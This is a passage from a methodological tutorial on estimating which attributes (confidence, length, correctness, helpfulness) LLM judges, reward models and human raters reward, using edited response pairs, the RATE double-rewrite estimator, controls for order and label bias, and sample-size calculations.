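> The Earth takes exactly 365.24 days to go round the Sun, so a 365-day calendar drifts by more than three weeks every century. An extra day every four years fixes this completely.

This does sound more confident, but it adds a fact about the size of the drift. It also turns "about" into "exactly" and "most of the slip" into all of it, which makes both statements false. A better instruction specifies what may change and what must stay:

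> Rewrite this answer so that the writer sounds certain. Change only words that show how sure the writer is, such as "I think" and "should". Keep every fact and number, and keep words that limit a claim, such as "about" and "most of". Do not add facts, reasons or examples. Keep the sentences in the same order and the length within three words of the original. If nothing in the answer shows how sure the writer is, reply "no edit". Otherwise, return only the rewritten answer.

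The confident version from earlier, with "without doubt" and "will correct most of the slip", follows these rules.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used similar rules. They told Claude Opus 5 to preserve all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms, to keep the length about the same, and to leave statements about other researchers' work as certain as they were. The model rewrote each section without seeing the rest of the paper, which gave it less opportunity to bring in outside material.

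A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write the instruction, listing what the rewriter may change and what it must keep.
2. Try it on about 30 varied responses and read every result beside its original. Revise the instruction and test it again on new responses.
3. Settle on the final wording, then produce a version with more of the attribute and a version with less of it from each original.
4. Check both versions before seeing any judge's scores. Allow a fixed number of retries, and if either version still fails, set both aside.
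5. Log each rejected edit with its original, the reason for rejecting it and the number of attempts.

Editing in both directions matters because comparing an edited response with an untouched original also measures the effects of rewriting. In the peer-review experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29 out of 10, the high-confidence versions 4.74 and the low-confidence versions 4.52. Comparing the two rewritten versions suggests that Gemini rewards confidence slightly and that something else about the rewrites lowered their scores. Comparing only the originals with the high-confidence versions could have led to the opposite conclusion, that Gemini penalizes confidence. One known difference from the originals is that Claude had instructions to delete all references to appendices. This affected both rewrites, so it matters less when comparing them with each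 other.

### Rejected edits

Discarding failed edits protects the comparison within each pair, but it changes which responses the average describes. Suppose an experimenter starts with 500 answers to trivia questions and 500 to medical questions. Sounding confident raises the score by 0.2 points for trivia and 1.0 point for medicine, so the average effect is 0.6. Medical answers are full of qualifications that are hard to remove without changing the advice, so only 250 of those edits pass the checks, compared with 450 of the trivia edits. The average among the remaining pairs is

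$$\frac{450 \times 0.2 + 250 \times 1.0}{700} \approx 0.49.$$

Each of the 700 pairs is fine individually, but together they include too few medical answers to represent the original set. With a log of rejected edits, the experimenter can notice this and weight each topic by its share of the original set, which brings the estimate back to 0.6. This correction assumes that the medical answers that passed resemble those that failed. If the failures were the answers with the most serious warnings, the experimenter should report that the result doesn't cover them.

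Checking the edits sometimes removes only a few. To test their certainty measure, Belem and colleagues had two models each edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain and less certain. After discarding edits that changed the meaning too much, they kept 786 of the more certain versions and 790 of the less certain ones, out of a possible 800 each. These findings were single sentences, though, and edits to longer responses can fail in more ways.

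### Checking the versions

An edit that passes a manipulation check can still change much besides the intended attribute. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of each of 19 attributes, including humour, politeness and supportiveness. They assumed that each set would vary only in its intended attribute. Small models that they trained on these comments could tell higher levels from lower ones at least 98% of the time. In their sample set for supportiveness, however, the least supportive comment has 57 words, the middle one 18 and the most supportive 49. The middle comment also leaves out the remark that the post was a joke. A judge who preferred the most supportive comment to the middle one might have liked its length, energy or extra content.

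The manipulation check should use raters who won't also serve as judges, since asking judges about confidence would reveal the experiment's purpose. Raters should compare the two versions side by side. Belem and colleagues found that tools that scored one sentence at a time mostly missed increases in certainty because the originals already scored near the maximum. One tool scored a sentence with "suggested" at 0.997 and the same sentence with "strongly support" at 0.999. An LLM judge shown both versions together picked the more certain one in 91 of 100 such pairs. Each pair needs several raters because people often disagree about certainty.

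A checker compares the facts by listing the claims in each version and looking for any that appear in only one. Software can help, but its scores may also reflect the intended change. In a study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, an automatic measure of factual consistency gave the high-confidence papers a score of 0.965 and the low-confidence papers 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that express certainty) raised the low-confidence score to 0.935, so much of the gap came from the hedging itself. Their measure of overall similarity in meaning was at least 0.997 for every version, so it did little to distinguish them, and a measure like this could easily miss a single wrong number.

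A program can count the words, sentences, list items, headings, bold phrases and numerals in each version. Small differences in the same direction across most pairs deserve more attention than a few large differences in opposite directions, because a consistent difference can be mistaken for an effect of the target attribute.

These counts and lists cover only the differences the experimenter thought of. To find others, reviewers who don't know the target attribute can read a sample of pairs in random order and write down every difference they notice. If they keep mentioning friendliness in an experiment on confidence, the instruction needs more work. Highlighting the changed words speeds up the review of long texts. In the peer-review experiment, about 80% of the sentences in the high-confidence papers and 72% in the low-confidence papers were identical to the originals.

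### Editing hedges and boosters separately

The checks on the peer-review papers also showed that the edits added far more hedges than they removed. The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The low-confidence versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, but the high-confidence versions had so few to remove that the rate fell by less than one. All six LLM reviewers favoured the high-confidence versions over the low-confidence ones, but this mostly compared papers with few hedges to papers with many, so it couldn't show whether boosters mattered.

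Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore made three more versions of every paper, using word lists and simple rules to change mainly hedges or mainly boosters in the existing rewrites.

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| High-confidence, boosters removed | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| High-confidence, hedges added | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Low-confidence | 13.6 | 0.8 |
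| Low-confidence, boosters added | 12.3 | 2.9 |

Three models reviewed the new versions. Adding hedges to the high-confidence papers lowered all three models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the hedged version lower for 39% of papers, higher for 6%, and the same for the rest. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the version without them lower for 23% of papers and higher for 14%. Adding boosters to the low-confidence papers also lowered all three models' scores, although boosters are supposed to make writing sound more confident.

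The experiment doesn't show whether hedges or boosters have more effect per word on LLM reviewers, because the edits differed in size. The rules added about six hedges per 1,000 words and removed fewer than two boosters. This difference could explain why the reviewers appeared to care less about boosters than about hedges, which they seemed to dislike.

The method of editing could also explain these results. Both edits that inserted words lowered scores with every reviewer, while the edit that deleted words had little effect. Reviewers who disliked clumsy insertions would produce much the same pattern. "May clearly suggest" is awkward regardless of how confident it sounds, and the manipulation checks counted hedges and boosters but did not measure fluency. Inserting neutral phrases by the same rules would help separate these explanations. The evidence that hedges lower scores is stronger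 than the evidence that boosters do, because the low-confidence papers also scored worse when Claude had written the hedges into the text itself.

### Planting an error

An edit for correctness needs a correct original, and small errors are easy to miss. The leap-year answer says that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun. That is the length of the cycle of the seasons, whereas a full orbit measured against the stars takes about 365.26 days. Few judges will mind the slip, but it means that a version with one planted error contains two. Wadhawan and colleagues, who edited answers to questions about images, treated the answers in an existing dataset as correct. If an original is already wrong, an edit may only replace one mistake with another. Someone should check every claim in an original against a reliable source before anyone edits it.

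The planted error also needs checking. An extra day every five years adds 0.2 of a day per year, more than 80% of the 0.24-day slip, so the edited sentence's claim that this "should correct most of the slip" is arithmetically true. The sentence misleads only by implying that leap years come every five years, and a strict judge could fairly accept it. If the original had said "The calendar adds an extra day every four years", the same one-word edit would have made it plainly false.

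To keep the writing equally fluent, the rewriter should replace words with others of the same kind and adjust anything that depends on them. In one example from Wadhawan and colleagues, an answer describes four people near a truck, three in front and one in the background. The edited version has six, five in front and one in the background. If only the total had changed, a judge could have caught the error from the contradiction without looking at the picture.

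Wadhawan and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for each kind of question, because general instructions often led to irrelevant changes, longer answers or a different style. Their edited answers differed from the originals by an average of 6 words, compared with 30 to 97 in four other datasets of paired answers about images. For colours and numbers, they also regularly updated a list of the most common replacements and barred GPT-4o from using them. Without such a list, a rewriter might use "teal" or "seven" in so many wrong answers that the word alone would be enough to identify the error.

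Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% of the edited answers were wrong in the intended way. They looked only at content, so the figure doesn't measure fluency. Readers who don't know which version contains the error could judge fluency by comparing how naturally the two read.

The number of changed words is also a poor guide to an error's severity. One of these edits changed the number of women holding teddy bears from three to two. Another, also for a counting question, changed several road signs to none and described the streets as "empty of any directives". An experimenter who wants errors of known severity can write them at two or three levels of severity and ask people who know the right answer how badly each would mislead a reader. Changing the length of a year from 365.24 to 365.42 days gets a detail wrong but leaves the rule for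 leap years intact, while a wrong rule would lead readers to expect leap years at the wrong times.

A serious error may still be hard to notice. To measure how noticeable it is separately, the experimenter can show the edited answer to readers who haven't heard about the error, ask them to look for mistakes, and count how many find it.

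## Cancelling a rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting twice

Checks on edited responses catch only the off-target changes that someone notices. The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), developed by Reber and colleagues, is designed to correct for the others without listing them. A language model rewrites a response to add or remove the target attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. The experimenter compares the two rewrites and sets the original aside. If the model fixes typos whenever it rewrites, neither rewrite has any, so typos can't cause a difference in their scores.

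### Three estimators

Let $x_i$ be a prompt, $y_i$ the response to it, and $R$ the judge's score. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the response has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't, with $n_1$ responses of one sort and $n_0$ of the other. The naive estimator uses only the original responses:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i).$$

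This is the average score with the attribute minus the average score without it, so it includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the attribute.

Now let $s_{i0}$, $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ be the judge's scores for the original response, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} s_{i0} - s_{i1} & \text{if } w_i = 1, \\ s_{i1} - s_{i0} & \text{if } w_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

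The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} s_{i2} - s_{i1} & \text{if } w_i = 1, \\ s_{i1} - s_{i2} & \text{if } w_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

Each difference $\delta_i$ is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. To estimate the effect in each group, we average $\delta_i$ separately over the responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't. The mean of these two averages, weighted by group size, estimates the overall effect.

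Rewriting each response twice is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. The judge still scores only two texts per response, but the experimenter has to check two rewrites instead of one.

### The typo example

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that a reward model should ignore, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that started with one. The table gives the scores for two of their reviews, one of which has typos in 30% of its words.

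| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The review with typos begins with "It". GPT-4o's first rewrite begins with "Great" but also corrects the spelling, which raises the score by 2 points. The single-rewrite difference therefore includes 2 points that come from the spelling rather than the opening vowel. The second rewrite begins with "It" again but keeps the corrected spelling, so the double-rewrite difference is zero. With only these two reviews, the naive estimate would be −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate −0.05.

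The other review opens with "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, and then to "My ex-girlfriend" to remove the vowel. Few experimenters would have thought to look for this change to the story, but both rewrites contain it, so it is unlikely to affect the comparison.

The rewriter doesn't have to correct every typo. In another published example, GPT-4o corrected the typos in the opening sentence but left dozens further down. The second rewrite left them too, and the two rewrites scored almost the same.

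### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average, and settle on the true effects as the number of responses grows, if two things hold:

1. The off-target features of a rewritten text come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changed the attribute.
2. Those features add to the score separately, without interacting with the target attribute or with the features that rewriting never changes.

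They offer these as conditions that guarantee a correct answer, and make no claim that every rewriter and judge will meet them.

The proof is short. Under the second assumption, the score is the sum of a part that depends on the target attribute and the unchanging features, and a part $h$ that depends on whatever the rewriter may alter. Write $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the value of that part in the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. Each difference is then the true effect plus an error:

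| Original response | Error in the single-rewrite difference | Error in the double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | $h_0 - h_1$ | $h_2 - h_1$ |
| Lacks the attribute | $h_1 - h_0$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |

The first assumption makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal on average, so the double-rewrite error averages zero. The two texts must be in the same state, but the two rewrites can make different numbers of corrections. In the typo example, the first rewrite makes all the corrections and the second makes none.

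The method works well for typos because a rewriter can fix them only once. Other changes build up, so if every pass loses a little detail, the second rewrite has lost more than the first, and $h_2$ is lower than $h_1$. The table shows that the resulting errors have opposite signs for responses that began with the attribute and responses that began without it. If the two groups are the same size and have similar losses, the errors roughly cancel in the overall estimate but remain in the separate estimates for each group.

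How much a round trip loses depends heavily on the model. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of instructions that should undo each other, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and merging them again. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 96.8. After ten, the scores were 14.7 and 80.9. The documents were long, the edits were demanding, and irrelevant files were included, so changing the tone of a short answer should do far less damage. Still, an experimenter starting now has good reason to use a stronger rewriter than GPT-4o.

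### Length

The first assumption is less likely to hold for length. A rewriter may drop facts when it shortens an answer, and may repeat or invent material when it lengthens one. Let $h_{\text{long}}$ be the average contribution of the off-target features after lengthening, and $h_{\text{short}}$ their average contribution after shortening. The long rewrite is the second one if the answer began long and the first if it began short, but the error is $h_{\text{long}} - h_{\text{short}}$ in both cases. Neither a larger sample nor an even mix of long and short originals therefore removes it.

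Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Four began short and four long. If rewriting twice affected both groups alike, their scores should have moved by similar amounts. The four short answers all scored higher after two rewrites, by 0.025 on average. Two of the long answers gained slightly and two lost more, for an average loss of 0.009. Eight answers are too few to settle much, and the short originals may have been sloppier. But the pattern is consistent with shortening having removed content from the long answers that lengthening couldn't put back.

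The choice of estimator matters a lot in this small sample. In the single-rewrite comparisons, the longer text wins all eight times, by an average of 0.019. In the double-rewrite comparisons, it wins five times, by an average of 0.002.

Another published answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, shows how hard it can be to say which estimate is better. The original had roughly 70 words and scored 0.113. The first rewrite lengthened it to 115 words and scored 0.127, and the second shortened that to 55 words and scored 0.138. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is therefore positive, while the double-rewrite estimate is negative. Rewriting smoothed out a clumsy phrase in the original, which is the sort of change that the method is meant to cancel. But a leftover placeholder for a web link stayed in the longer rewrite and disappeared only in the shorter one,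 so the two rewrites differ in more than length.

Deleted content causes a more obvious failure when the attribute is helpfulness. One response listed five hit songs from the 2000s. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o returned "Here are some songs from the 2000s" with no songs. Asked to make that more helpful, it mentioned songs that the reader "might enjoy exploring" but again listed none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068, so the single-rewrite difference was 0.043 and the double-rewrite difference was 0.009. The single-rewrite difference is more informative here because the second rewrite was not helpful either. An experimenter who uses RATE therefore needs a manipulation check on both rewrites.

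### Correctness

Planting an error and correcting one are different tasks. To make the leap-year answer wrong, a rewriter changes "four" to "five". When told to correct the answer, it may restore "four", but it may also fix the slip about the length of an orbit or add a sentence of explanation. It can restore "four" only because it knows the rule for leap years. If the planted error were a changed appointment date, the rewriter would have to guess the original.

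The correctness example also shows what goes wrong when only the second assumption fails. In the invented scores for the leap-year answer, confident wording raises the wrong version's score more than the correct version's. Suppose the original is correct and hedged, and the rewriter removes hedges whenever it rewrites, as some models tend to.

| Comparison | Correct version | Wrong version | Difference |
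|---|---|---|---|
| Only correctness changes | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Single rewrite | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Double rewrite | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

Both rewrites are equally confident, so the first assumption holds perfectly. The double-rewrite estimate is still less than half the true effect for the hedged original, because judges penalize the error less in confident prose. The method measured the effect of correctness on text in the rewriter's own style. A chatbot developer may want that effect if the chatbot writes in a similar style, but it is weak evidence about the effect for answers written by people.

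Rewriting twice is unnecessary when a program can make the edit by replacing one word, because there are no unintended changes to cancel.

### Experiments with known answers

Reber and colleagues ran the typo experiment at several rates of misspelling, using the reward model FsfairX. As they added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

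For a second test they needed a judge whose scores don't depend on length, so they used as the reward the output of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, from no correlation to a sample in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose sharply with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

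A third experiment measured how strongly ArmoRM rewards helpfulness in 5,148 responses while the researchers varied how often helpful responses were also complex. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed constant. The naive estimate grew with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. Both the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates were much steadier, and the double-rewrite estimate varied least.

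These are good tests of whether RATE resists correlations in the data, as intended, but they test its assumptions less strictly. Changing a first letter is simple to reverse, and typo correction works the same way in both directions. In the test of length, the judge responded only to sentiment, so a rewriter could have dropped or invented many facts without much effect on the score. A harder test would use a judge known to reward factual detail but not length.

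### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive and double-rewrite estimators to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Because the models score on different scales, they divided each effect by the spread of the scores. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

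The company NCSOFT built a reward model to avoid several supposed biases of FsfairX, including a bias towards length. The naive estimates show good progress on length. The double-rewrite estimates show a smaller improvement, and they indicate that the new model may have begun to penalize complexity.

The gap between the estimates is solid evidence that the naive ones mix the effect of length with other effects, but weaker evidence that the true effect of length is small. GPT-4o was instructed to make each answer "longer" or "shorter" and change nothing else, so it had to lengthen answers by padding them. A reward model that gives little credit for padding might still score answers higher when the extra length comes with added detail.

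### People as judges

When people judge the pairs, they choose between two rewritten texts and never see the original, which is how Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences. Because both texts are rewritten, neither stands out as the polished one. But the results apply only to polished text, and people may react differently to confidence or formatting in an answer full of typos.

Reber and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to judges that return a relative preference between two responses. This is true for a difference in scores, but not for the probability of choosing one response, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens towards 0% and 100%.

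Suppose the target attribute is worth 2 points, which would give the version that has it an 88% chance of winning. The two rewrites also differ in off-target ways, which favour that version by 3 points in half the pairs and count against it by 3 points in the other half. The average score difference is

$$\frac{(2 + 3) + (2 - 3)}{2} = 2,$$

so a reward model's scores give the right answer. The preference rate is the average of the chances at differences of 5 and −1 points:

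$$\frac{99.3\% + 26.9\%}{2} \approx 63\%.$$

Off-target differences have cut the preference rate from 88% to 63% even though they cancel out in the scores. Balanced errors like these always pull the rate towards 50%, so people look more indifferent than they are. Typo corrections don't have this effect, because both texts in each pair contain the same ones. With human judges, off-target changes should therefore match within each pair, not just on average. Asking for ratings instead of choices helps, but a rating scale with a top and a bottom also flattens differences near its ends.

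### Parallel rewrites and paraphrases

An experimenter can avoid the round trip by making both versions directly from the original, as in the peer-review experiment on confidence. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses the same design, with one rewrite to add an attribute and a separate one to remove it. With this design, the helpful version of the song list would start from the five songs instead of from an empty promise.

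The drawback is that one of the two instructions may ask for something the response already has. If a rewriter is told to add lists to an answer already made of lists, it may return the answer unchanged, including its typos, while the version without lists has its typos fixed. The two versions would then differ in typos as well as lists, which is the same problem a single rewrite has. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used rewriters from three companies in their final tests, reasoning that a result common to all three is less likely to come from one model's tendencies. Tendencies that the models share would still affect the results, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation of intended from unintended changes. Running parallel and double rewrites on the same responses would be a useful check, because lost content should affect the two designs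 differently.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) is a method for combining the scores of several LLM judges. It uses single rewrites that pass automatic checks, and Shin and Sala analyse how much error imperfect rewrites can cause.

A different approach is to measure how much a judge reacts to rewording of any kind. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this for edited prompts. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Using this comparison, they reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to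 patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant. They did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

The same comparison would work for responses. An experimenter who edits the leap-year answer to sound confident could also paraphrase it, changing as many words but keeping the hedges. This matters most when counting changed verdicts, because a judge that reacts erratically to any rewording will change many of them. Erratic reactions in opposite directions largely cancel in an average score difference. However, a paraphrase can't reveal side effects specific to one kind of edit, such as the loss of facts when an answer is shortened.

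## Raters, sample size and cost

After checking the edited pairs, the experimenter has to decide who will judge them, how to present them and how many to use. Presentation can shift the preference rate, and a study with too few pairs will detect only large effects.

### Who judges

Judges should resemble the people whose preferences the experimenter wants to measure. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for judging tone or formatting in everyday answers, but a poor one for planted errors in medical answers, because raters who can't see the error have no reason to prefer either version. An experimenter can also give the same pairs to crowd workers and experts and compare their judgments. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 ordinary comparisons.

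Hired raters judge answers to questions they didn't ask. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people in the United States rated pairs of responses to 100 prompts from PRISM. About half read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. The readers' average score was within half a point of the original users' average on a 100-point scale, though readers and original users could still disagree about individual pairs.

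Researchers are convenient expert judges, but they know what the study is testing. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with questions that needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged the answers themselves. They knew the attribute and could easily recognise a vague answer, so outside specialists would have given stronger evidence, though at a higher cost.

### Order, labels and wording

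Participants in the text-and-audio study read or heard the two responses one after the other and rated the second more favourably, by an estimated 2.6 points. This effect did not differ significantly between reading and listening. The simplest protection for an edited pair is to show the version with more of the target attribute first in a random half of the judgements and second in the rest. The order effect then favours neither version on average, although it still adds noise and pulls the preference rate towards 50%.

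LLM judges should see every pair in both orders, because the effect of order on their choices is hard to predict. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three models on 4,500 pairs of jokes, chatbot responses or summaries, changing the positions and the A and B labels separately. The models return a choice and its probability without writing any text. One model, Perplexity Decider, favoured the first text by 4.6 percentage points when judging jokes and the second by 4.4 points when judging chatbot responses. Another, Clef Flash, showed almost no position effect but favoured label A by 8.6 points for jokes and label B by 8.2 points for summaries. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the results worse on another. Swapping the two texts while always labelling the first one A balances both position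 and label.

The wording of the question matters too. Agrawal and Mamidi asked the models which text was worse, rather than which was better, and counted the other text as preferred. This lowered Clef Flash's agreement with human preferences on summaries by 23.4 percentage points. People may be less sensitive to this change, but an experimenter should still choose one wording before the study and report it.

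The meaning of the preference rate also depends on the question raters are given. Raters report a preference when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?", but judge facts when asked "Which answer is more accurate?" A rater could sensibly prefer the confident leap-year answer and still consider both versions equally accurate.

Preferences collected from readers may not carry over to a voice assistant. In the text-and-audio study, readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, a rate that chance could explain. The association between length and ratings was also about 40% stronger among readers than among listeners. Many of the disagreements were over close calls. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with clearer differences, but edited pairs are often close calls.

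### Near-identical texts

A rater who doesn't care about length can judge an ordinary pair on many other grounds. An edited pair leaves few of those grounds, which affects the judgements in two ways.

First, the edit stands out. A rater who sees the same sentence twice, once with "I think" and once with "without doubt", will look straight at the words that changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some features related differently to human choices in edited pairs than in ordinary training data. They suggest greater salience as one plausible reason but didn't test it. If they are right, a side-by-side preference rate describes raters who have noticed the difference, while a chatbot user normally sees one answer and may never think about its tone.

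Second, raters who notice the difference but don't care about it have no other basis for choosing, so they may call a tie. In the text-and-audio study, readers' scores for the two responses differed by an average of 3.3 points when they declared a tie and 41.7 points when they picked a winner. An edit that changes the score by only a few points will often result in a tie.

How often edited pairs end in ties depends on the edit. Raters in MultiPref, which uses ordinary pairs, marked 26% of judgements as ties. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 edited pairs per attribute, and between 2 and 15 of those pairs had no usable majority because of ties or three-way splits. The share of individual judgements that were ties could have been higher. Their edits were large, as the lengthened answer about exercise shows, so one-word edits may well produce more ties.

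Without a tie option, indifferent raters have to guess. If the order is random, their guesses split about evenly, which pulls the preference rate towards 50% and hides how many raters were indifferent. A tie option records that number, but careless raters can also use it to finish quickly. For edited pairs, the information is usually worth that risk. A tie doesn't show whether the rater missed the difference or saw it and dismissed it. To check, the experimenter can show the rater a few pairs again after all the comparisons and ask them to point out what changed.

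### Attentive raters who don't know the attribute

Broukhim and colleagues began the text-and-audio study with a pair in which one response made sense and the other was nonsense. They excluded anyone who preferred the nonsense, which removed 5 of 53 readers and 7 of 53 listeners. A two-option check catches only about half of the people who click at random, so a similar number of careless raters probably got through. Three such checks would let through one in eight random clickers.

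The check used to screen raters should come before the first edited pair and shouldn't involve the target attribute. If an experimenter dropped raters for missing a planted error, the remaining raters would be those best at spotting errors, and the experimenter would overestimate how much raters in general penalize them.

Raters who see ten answers in a row, each in a hedged and a confident version, will soon work out what the study is about. Some may then choose the version they think the researchers want. Mixing in ordinary pairs and pairs edited for other attributes makes the pattern harder to see, but if half the pairs are fillers, the researchers must pay for twice as many judgements. Limiting the number of pairs per rater also helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each person at most three in each study.

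If the order of the pairs is random, the experimenter can test whether guessing the study's purpose affected the results by comparing each rater's first edited pair with the later ones. Raters can't see a pattern in a single pair, so a preference that appears only in later pairs may be the result of guessing. The most thorough way to hide the comparison is to show each rater only one version, as in the résumé experiment. This takes many more raters, because differences in how generously people score no longer cancel within a pair.

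Asking raters for written reasons, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, encourages careful reading, but it may also lead raters to look for any difference they can put into words. The reasons are weak evidence of what caused a choice. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people's stated reasons reflected the qualities they perceived in a response more than its measured features. For example, a rater who preferred a response because it was longer may sincerely report that it was more helpful.

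### Analysing the choices

Suppose an experimenter collects 200 judgements, each from a different rater on a different pair. In these invented results, 90 raters choose the confident version, 60 choose the hedged one and 50 call a tie. Among the $n = 150$ decided judgements, the preference rate is $p = 60\%$, and its 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 0.078,$$

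or about 52% to 68%.

Leaving out ties is a sound way to test whether judges lean in either direction, but it can exaggerate how much the attribute matters. Suppose 200 judgements split 90 to 60, with 50 ties. The preference rate among decided judgements is 60%, and it would also be 60% if the split were 18 to 12, with 170 ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 57.5% in the first case and 51.5% in the second. A report should give the number of ties and the number of votes for each side, so that readers can calculate either figure.

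The simple interval assumes independent judgements. When several raters judge each pair and each rater judges several pairs, a model with effects for both is more suitable:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha + \gamma s_{ij} + u_i + v_j.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the chance that rater $j$ chooses the version of pair $i$ with more of the attribute, given that the rater doesn't call a tie. The term $s_{ij}$ is ½ if that version came first and −½ if it came second, so $\gamma$ measures the order effect. The term $u_i$ captures how much the effect of the edit varies between pairs, and $v_j$ captures how much it varies between raters. If several pairs come from one prompt, the model needs a further term for the prompt. Agrawal and Mamidi handled the same problem by treating texts from a shared source as a cluster when calculating their intervals.

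The constant $\alpha$ describes a typical rater and a typical pair. With $\alpha = 1$, that rater chooses the version with more of the attribute 73% of the time. If the pair effects have a standard deviation of 2 and raters don't differ, the average rate across all pairs is only about 66%, because the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%. A report should state whether its preference rate is for a typical rater and pair or an average across all of them.

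Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate an individual's weight well. An edited-pair study of ordinary size can likewise estimate how much raters vary, but it shouldn't be used to identify which raters prefer long answers.

### How many pairs

Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. To distinguish a true preference rate $p$ from 50%, the number of decided, independent pairs is approximately

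$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

| True preference rate | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the sample needed. If 26% of judgements are ties, as in MultiPref, collecting 194 judgements without a tie requires about 263 pairs.

A study with 100 decided pairs reaches 80% power only for preference rates of about 64% or more, so a null result doesn't rule out a moderate preference. Comparisons between two rates are even less precise. Bharadwaj and colleagues used about 100 pairs per feature to measure how much retraining changed reward models' preference rates, and their 95% intervals were 20 to 30 percentage points wide.

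Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample. Suppose judges prefer confident wording 60% of the time in wrong answers and 50% of the time in correct ones. Detecting that difference takes about 388 decided pairs of each kind, or 776 in all, four times as many as detecting the 60% preference alone.

### Three judgements on one pair

Three raters who judge the same pair react to the same edit. If the confident version happens to read badly, all three may reject it for that reason. Their choices therefore overlap in what they reveal about confidence in general. With $m$ judgements on each pair, the design effect

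$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

gives the factor by which the overlap inflates the variance. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike two judgements on one pair tend to be.

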